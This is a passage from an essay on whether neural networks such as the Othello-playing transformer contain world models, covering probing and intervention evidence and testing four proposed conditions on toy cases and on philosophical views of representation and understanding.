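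Late in the game, the network may use some rules instead of its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct and the earliest at which the legal moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Near the end, most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the represented board in late positions still worked, reducing the average number of mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may contain several circuits, or that it makes an early guess and later refines it using the board.

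The edits can also help explain individual predictions. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much this affected the probability of the top-ranked move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. Strategy may explain the difference, because whether a move is good depends on much more of the board than whether it is legal.

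### New games and new rules

Most tests of prediction have used new random games, like those in training. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, on the same two sets of games, one random and one from championships. After training on nearly 24 million random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the rate would have been below about 0.2%. After training on all the championship games, the models had error rates of 3.3% to 13.7% for one move and 21.9% to 37.2% for two.

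Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal representations and found them very similar after a linear mapping, with average similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence for a model of the board than the earlier probes. But they compared the networks only with each other, and two networks could be similar because both stored the list of moves in much the same way. These networks had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The paper's one-move results are better evidence that networks of different designs can learn the game.

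The original network is also less reliable than its error rate suggests. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the probability the network gave to illegal moves, instead of checking only whether its top-ranked move was legal. That probability rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. A network that stored the exact rules and applied them to a correct board should not get worse as the board fills up. Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate late in the game, so errors in the network's representation of the board may be part of the cause. We could test this by correcting a misread square and checking whether the illegal move disappears.

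Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell apart different ways of breaking the rules. This result is less striking than finding a representation of the board, because training directly rewards the network for identifying legal moves. It also doesn't show that the network represents a general rule about trapping discs.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained individual transformers on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. In another, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The same list of moves can therefore produce different boards in different games. Linear directions found with standard Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as directions found with that game, so the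 network had not built two separate board representations.

In a third pair, the games had the same rules, but Chawla and colleagues scrambled which token stood for which square. The representations of the two boards looked unrelated at first, but after a rotation they were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.68 for random directions. When the researchers gave the network a standard game and rotated its activations at almost any layer, it predicted the right moves for the scrambled version nearly perfectly. This is strong evidence that the network's representation of the board does not depend on particular tokens.

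These networks had trained on both games, so the experiments don't show how a network would perform under rules it had never encountered. In earlier tests by Vafa and colleagues, a network trained on random games was consistent in how it continued games from the same board, but it did not use the board as the starting point for new tasks.

Evidence from chess is also mixed. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a chess network consistently chose valid moves in positions very different from its training games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested other chess networks against opponents that tried to provoke illegal moves. One network trained on human games seemed reliable at first, but the opponents succeeded much more often when games began with 10 to 30 random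 moves per player. A network's average accuracy in unfamiliar positions can therefore be high even when an opponent can still provoke illegal moves.

### What the label implies

Mitchell accepts that the network's internal representation of the board causes its predictions. But she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use for answering questions. She writes that if the students are right about the bag of heuristics, the network is more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery and could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

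The comparison with Ptolemy is less dismissive of the network than it sounds, since his epicycle for Mars tracked something real. The larger board is also a harsh test, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail even if it had learned the rule about trapping discs perfectly. A fairer test would train networks on games that never used certain lines of squares, then check whether they flipped discs correctly along those lines. A network should succeed if it has learned a general rule, but not if it has learned a separate rule for each line.

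*Case Study*, an audit on the Mechanistic Validity website, gives the verdict "causally suggestive". It accepts that a probe can read the board from the network and that editing the network's representation of the board changes its moves, but says that the label "world model" implies more, such as planning and reasoning about hypothetical positions. It also objects that nobody has removed the whole representation to see whether the network needs it, that edits might have side effects, and that the network might use heuristics that merely correlate with the board.

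The first complaint is justified, because changing one square at a time shows that the board can control the predictions but not that every prediction depends on it. Brodjian and colleagues' results partly answer the second. Their edits in standard Othello reduced the error over all possible moves by about 70%, so any side effects were much smaller than the improvement. The third complaint is weaker, because a heuristic such as "recently played squares are occupied" would not produce the right legal moves on thousands of altered boards. The audit also wrongly attributes a linear representation to Li and colleagues, who thought theirs was non-linear, and wrongly lists the endgame as untested, although Nanda and colleagues edited boards there.

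Li and colleagues used "world model" in a more modest sense, to mean an understandable model of the process that produces a sequence. They said only that theirs could control the network's behaviour "in certain situations". The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed doesn't require planning either. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* defends the result with an analogy. If someone called out legal moves during your Othello game, and you then found two kinds of seeds laid out in the exact pattern of the board, you would conclude that the caller had been keeping track of it. Li and colleagues went further by changing the network's internal representation of the board, which changed the moves it predicted.

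So the two sides disagree less about the experiments than about what "world model" should mean. There is good evidence that the network models the board, but much weaker evidence that it models the game as a whole. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with a hidden model of both the rules and the board. But a collection of local rules can give the right board almost every time with no part that corresponds to the single rule about trapping discs.

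For the network trained on random games, the verdicts on the four conditions are:

| Condition | Reading about the board | Reading about the network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents | It keeps track of nearly every square, less accurately late in the game. | Linear probes can read the board from its activations. | Strong |
| Explains | Its board accounts for which moves are legal, but it may lack a general rule for flips. | The board accounts for most predictions, though shortcuts may contribute late in the game. | Moderate |
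| Predicts | It almost always ranks a legal move first in new random games. | The board tells an investigator which moves it will favour, but not when it will make a mistake. | Strong for familiar games, weak for new rules |
| Responds to intervention | After a change to one square, its board yields the right legal moves, even for impossible positions. | Its predictions change to match the edited board. | Strong for single squares and the next move |

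## Whether the four conditions are independent, necessary and sufficient

The Othello network does fairly well on all four conditions. Many other systems meet some conditions and fail the rest, so we can use them to check whether each condition excludes anything that the others allow. Five are especially useful:

- **An unused copy.** A network on the row of five cells holds the marker's position twice, but its reports depend on only one copy. The structure we are judging is the other copy.
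- **A complete lookup table.** A program lists every run of up to 20 moves, about two million in all, with the cell where each run ends.
- **A replayed recording.** Someone records a good network's activations as it processes R, R, R, L, and later plays them back regardless of which moves arrive.
- **A thermostat.** A strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, and switches the heater off.
- **A stored correlation.** A forecaster holds only one figure, the 90% chance of a storm after a low barometer reading.

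On the reading about the network, or whatever device takes its place, we ask what an investigator can do by citing the structure:

| Structure | Represents | Explains | Predicts | Responds to intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recording | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

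The unused copy predicts every report because it always agrees with the copy that the network uses, but changing the unused copy has no effect. The recording does not predict new cases. After R, R, R it holds 4. If the next move is R instead of L, that value implies a report of 4, but the replay reports 3. Overwriting the 4 would not change this report, because each value comes from the recording and not from the value before it.

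Whether the lookup table fails to respond to intervention is open to dispute. Suppose we change the entry for R, R from 4 to 1. The program now reports 1 after R, R. If the next move is L, it looks up R, R, L and reports 3, although a marker in cell 1 would have moved to cell 0. Changing an entry therefore does not have the same consequences as changing the marker's position. We could get the right consequences by replacing the program's stored list of moves instead, but that would change its record of the input, and we would have to work out for ourselves which lists belong to which cell.

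Ma and Kanai discuss similar cases when they ask which computations could matter to consciousness. They require that a system's variables constrain one another and that this organisation show in how the system responds to interventions. A lookup table fails the first requirement, and a recording fails the second. A thermostat's strip bends reliably when heated, but a simple description of the strip has only one variable, so there is no mutual constraint.

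Our four conditions include no such requirement, and on this reading the thermostat meets them all. We can read the temperature from the strip, explain why the heater came on, predict when it will come on again, and switch it off by bending the strip. Almost any part that carries a signal from a target to an output would pass in the same way. To separate models from mere detectors, we also need the reading about the target, which concerns what the structure lets the system itself do:

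| Structure | Represents | Explains | Predicts | Responds to intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy | No | No | No | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Recording | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stored correlation | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The unused copy meets none of the four conditions because the network does nothing with it. The recording represents a past run, much as a photograph represents a past scene, but it does not track the marker's current run.

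Ramsey would deny that the thermostat represents anything. The table lists it as a representation because its state can be wrong. For example, a lit match held to the strip in a cold room switches off the heater. But the strip cannot indicate how warm the room will be in an hour, or what would happen if someone opened a window. Like Thobani's bicycle spring, it depends on its target for each new state.

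The stored correlation predicts storms only while nobody touches the barometer. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* emphasises that even a structure that perfectly predicts undisturbed events can lack what an agent needs. Suppose, as before, that the marker moves at random and we hear only its bumps against the ends. Cells 1 and 3 are mirror images, so a structure that held only the distance to the nearest end would predict the bumps as well as one that held the position. But an agent relying on that distance alone could not work out which way to push the marker to reach a prize in cell 4.

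These cases show that a structure can represent without predicting, and predict without responding to intervention. However, the conditions are not fully independent, because the intervention condition requires a structure to respond *as its content implies*, and only a structure that represents something has content. A gun's firing pin explains the shot, and pushing the pin fires the gun, but the pin has no content for the shot to match.

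### Whether explaining is redundant

There is a good case for dropping the second condition, explaining, if it is read as being about the network. If changing a structure changes the output in the way the structure's content implies, we already know how the output would have differed, which is what Woodward requires of an explanation. In the first table, both structures that respond to intervention also explain.

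The dormant pathway described earlier is a counterexample. Copying the sum of two units, a + b, from one run to another changed the report as expected. But the sum does not explain ordinary reports, because the copied value acted through a unit that is inactive unless an experimenter intervenes.

Someone who wants to drop the condition can reply that the sum fails more careful interventions. Changing a alone has no effect, so the content of the sum does not predict the result of every way of changing it. This is a good reply, but it makes the fourth condition much harder to test, because experimenters try only some of the possible interventions. Asking whether the structure explains ordinary outputs reminds them to check that the pathway they found is active when nobody intervenes.

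Explaining adds more if it is read as explaining the target. We could extend the lookup table to cover someone lifting the marker into another cell. Each step would then have seven possibilities, two moves and five lifts, so the table would need about 282 million entries for ten-step sequences alone. For the sequences it covers, the program could now represent the marker, predict where it will go and allow for interventions. But the table would list millions of cases in which the marker stays put at an end without containing any general rule about the ends.

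*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* uses compression to distinguish such memorising from understanding. A hypothesis H compresses the data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis, and L(D) is the number needed to list the data directly. Eleven rules generate every entry in the enormous table, so they compress it greatly. Ten of them each give the next cell for one combination of cell and move, and the eleventh puts a lifted marker in the cell where someone set it down. The ten rules for moves could be a lookup table with ten entries. The larger table is a poor explanation because it has a separate entry for every history, even when many histories lead to the same cell.

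Compression is not enough for explanation, as the earlier zip file example showed. But compression captures something the other three conditions miss, which is a reason to keep "explaining" as a condition, at least when it is read as being about the target.

### Models that do not meet all four

Astronomers cannot add mass to a star, but they can work out what more mass would do. For many stars, brightness rises roughly as mass to the power of 3.5, so a star with twice the Sun's mass should be about 11 times as bright. It has twice as much fuel but uses it 11 times as fast, so it should last about a sixth as long. Astronomers check this by comparing stars that formed together in a cluster, where the heaviest have already swollen into giants.

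Similarly, a historian who thinks that a plague arrived by sea cannot test this by rerouting the ships, but she can predict that burial records will show earlier deaths in the ports than in the inland towns.

If the fourth condition required an actual experiment, it would exclude these models. A more reasonable condition is that a model imply what an intervention would do and that some evidence support the implication. The intervention need not be physically possible, as Woodward argued about the moon and the tides. This doesn't justify skipping experiments on neural networks, which are usually easy to run.

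Other models explain well but predict poorly. Geologists explain many earthquakes by the movement of plates in the Earth's crust. Stress builds up along a fault where two plates are stuck, until the rock slips. Geologists can use this explanation to predict where most earthquakes will occur and which way the ground will move, but not the day of the next one. The third condition should therefore require a model to rule out some results in new cases, which a mere story does not do, but not to predict whatever we most want to know.

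A static map raises a different problem, because it has no changing states. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* does not count a purely static representation as a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* is more permissive and counts a network's stored connection between Marie Curie and physics as static understanding of the state of the world. It contrasts this with the dynamic understanding of a network that updates an Othello board.

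A static map can be a model without explaining its target, although the other conditions still apply. For example, a street map inside a network does not need to explain why the streets are where they are, but it should explain the directions the network gives. It should also make predictions, meaning that the network can use it to find routes no one has listed. If a bridge closes and we erase it from the map, the network should find another way across the river.

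### Those who ask for more

Some authors think that a system could have a good world model and still lack understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim that having such a model is not the same as understanding in the human sense, but they do not claim that AI systems cannot understand.

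Their first example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. The falling dominoes then test possible divisors. If one divides 641, dominoes fall along a "divisor stretch", and otherwise they fall along a "prime stretch". If we ask why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never fell, a good answer is that 641 is prime. Using a model that tracks each domino, we could give only a worse answer, that the domino before it never fell, and so on back through the machine.

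The example shows that predicting events and handling interventions are not enough for every kind of explanation. The domino model would correctly predict what happens if someone adds a domino and tests 642. But it would treat each number as a separate case, whereas a single fact about divisors covers them all. The example therefore supports keeping explaining as a separate condition. The domino model does badly on that condition if explaining means unifying many cases, but well if it means describing a mechanism.

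A defender of world models could add "641 is prime" to the model's states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if we can add any abstract state we like, no failure could count against the theory. That objection is fair when states are added after a failure, but the claim that a particular network represents primality is testable. If the claim is true, copying the relevant activations from a run on 641 into a run on 642 should make the network treat 642 as prime.

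Their second example is about mathematical proof. The mathematician Don Zagier gave a one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime p, it considers all triples of positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

x² + 4yz = p

For 13, there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A complicated rule pairs up all the triples except one, so their number is always odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up triples, but because their number is odd, at least one must pair with itself. That triple has y = z, so p is x² + (2y)². For 13, it is (3, 1, 1), and 13 = 3² + 2².

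A reader can check every step of the proof without seeing why anyone would think of the complicated rule. Henri Poincaré observed that most people won't say they understand a proof until they know why its steps come in the order they do. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model of the proof could be used to track its steps, but not to pick out the main idea or explain why a step was natural.

They also use Karl Popper's discussion of Niels Bohr's atomic theory. To explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies, Bohr proposed that electrons jump between fixed orbits. Popper held that someone unaware of this problem would not understand the theory as a solution to it.

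These are good reasons to distinguish modelling from understanding, which requires more. A structure can model an atom without also modelling the problems that physicists faced in 1913. The examples of the proof and the atom therefore do not show that the four conditions are insufficient for being a model.

#### Bridge principles

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* adds a requirement about the connection between a system and its target. To understand a property of the target, a system must contain an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising it, and must be able to use that model to derive facts about the property. Stable *bridge principles* must also connect the model to the target. For a neural network, these include the rules that turn events into inputs and those that turn outputs into claims. These rules must be in place before the system is used, and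 the system must apply them automatically as part of its own competence. A probe that an investigator trains later does not count, because the system never runs it.

The row of cells shows why bridge principles matter. Suppose someone miswires a network so that it receives L whenever the marker moves right, and R whenever it moves left. Nothing inside the network has changed, but because the marker starts in the middle, the network now holds a 1 whenever the marker is in cell 3. If it reports "cell 1", it is wrong. But if someone has also reversed its output labels, the 1 leads to the correct report, "cell 3". We cannot tell which cell the 1 stands for from the activations alone.

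This clarifies what representing a target requires more than it adds a fifth condition. But in another respect, the account requires less than the four conditions do. It treats causal understanding, which would have to support predictions about interventions, as a separate kind of understanding and does not develop it. A structure that captured the correlation between barometer readings and storms could therefore count as an understanding of that pattern, even if it predicted the weather wrongly after someone moved the needle.

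#### Three tiers

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* divides understanding into three tiers. In the lowest, *conceptual* understanding, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and was most active only for that bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" to a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

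The second tier is *state-of-the-world* understanding, which includes stored facts and the updated Othello board. The highest tier is *principled* understanding, in which a network replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The network that adds on circles is an example.

On this scheme, the bridge feature represents its target and affects the output, but it does not predict anything about the bridge by itself. The Othello board does much more, yet the network that maintains it may lack a general rule for trapping discs. The tiers therefore suggest that a network can model a state of affairs without understanding the principles behind it. The same network can also reach different tiers on different tasks.

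According to the paper, understanding need not be simple. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway computes a rough sum of about 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. People need simple principles because they can keep only a few things in mind, the paper argues, and a network has no such limit. But simple rules also help with new cases, so even a network with plenty of memory would benefit from them. For example, the ten rules for the row apply to a run of 21 moves, which has no entry in the table of two million runs.

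### Those who ask for less

Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, combines realism about internal structures with a pragmatic view of their content. In her view, the structures exist and have causes and effects, but she thinks we should not expect a theory of the mind to discover what they are really about. According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a statement that the structures represent something outside is a gloss on a purely causal theory. Researchers justify this gloss partly by how well it serves their interests, and one of its uses is to let them judge whether a state is accurate. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism.

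Activity in part of the brain's fusiform gyrus goes up when people see faces, but it also varies with other things in the environment. On Egan's view, as *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* presents it, scientists say that the activity represents faces because faces best suit what they want to communicate. The paper replies that in some areas of cognitive science, representational content is part of the theory and not just a helpful gloss.

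Other critics have accused Egan of calling content a gloss to avoid explaining it in natural terms. She answers in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the choice of content depends partly on objective facts and partly on what theorists want to explain. Egan keeps a structure's mathematical content, such as the function it computes, within the theory. Shagrir warns in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* that if we needed to know what a structure is about to say which function it computes, the computation would be partly a gloss too.

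In the row of cells, Egan's view fits the runs in which the marker never pushes against an end. The position and the count are equal on those runs, so an investigator can choose whichever description suits her purpose. Once the network has processed R, R, R, L, the two descriptions lead to different predictions, so she can no longer choose freely between them. Her interests may determine whether she asks about the marker or the moves, but not whether "this structure holds the marker's position" passes the tests. The fourth condition can therefore still hold on Egan's view, if the investigator fixes the gloss before she runs the experiment.

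The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected internal models for a more practical reason. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that simple intelligent behaviour works better without them, and that a robot should "use the world as its own model". One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices at MIT. Its arm started to move when the wheels stopped, without any signal from the steering system that a can was there, and its hand closed when something interrupted a beam between the fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

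Herbert shows that a system can do useful work without an internal model of its surroundings. This is consistent with the four conditions, which specify what a model is and do not imply that every successful system has one. If anything, Herbert is a reason to apply the conditions strictly, because much of what it did would also have fitted a description of it planning its trips with a map of the office.

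Sensing is not enough when a robot needs information about something its sensors cannot detect. To return to a room it cannot see, a robot needs to store something about where the room is. Around 1990, Maja Matarić, a student of Brooks, built a robot called Toto that learned the landmarks around it and could return to one that a person chose. Toto kept the quick reactions that Brooks favoured, but used them to build and follow a map.

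### Degrees and domains

If a structure can meet each condition to a greater or lesser extent, being a model is a matter of degree. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* takes this view of world models. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* says understanding also comes in degrees, and increases as a system compresses its target more and handles a wider range of changes.

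In astronomy, explanations improved gradually, and each step explained something that the previous one took for granted. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be in the near future by interpolating between careful observations. Kepler's ellipses explained the observed positions, and Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses. Carl Friedrich Gauss's work later suggested why gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If a field spreads out evenly from a point, it covers four times the area at twice the distance, so it is a quarter as strong.

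Combining the four conditions into a single score would be a mistake. The unused copy gives the marker's position perfectly but has no effect on the reports, while a crude structure might give the wrong position half the time but control every report. The two could get similar average scores, although an investigator would treat them very differently.

A structure may also be a good model only over a certain domain. Someone who can catch a ball on Earth has some internal grasp of how balls move, but would probably miss on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. In the row of cells, the trimmed count gives the right cell on every run of up to three moves, on 87.5% of runs of four or five, and on 75% of runs of six. We can reasonably call it a model of the marker's position on short runs.

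However, we have to choose the domain before we see the results. If someone calls the count a model of the marker and then excludes every run where the count fails, the claim can never be wrong. We need to be able to tell whether a run belongs to the domain without checking what the network reports. This allows "runs of up to three moves" but rules out "runs on which the network is not confused."
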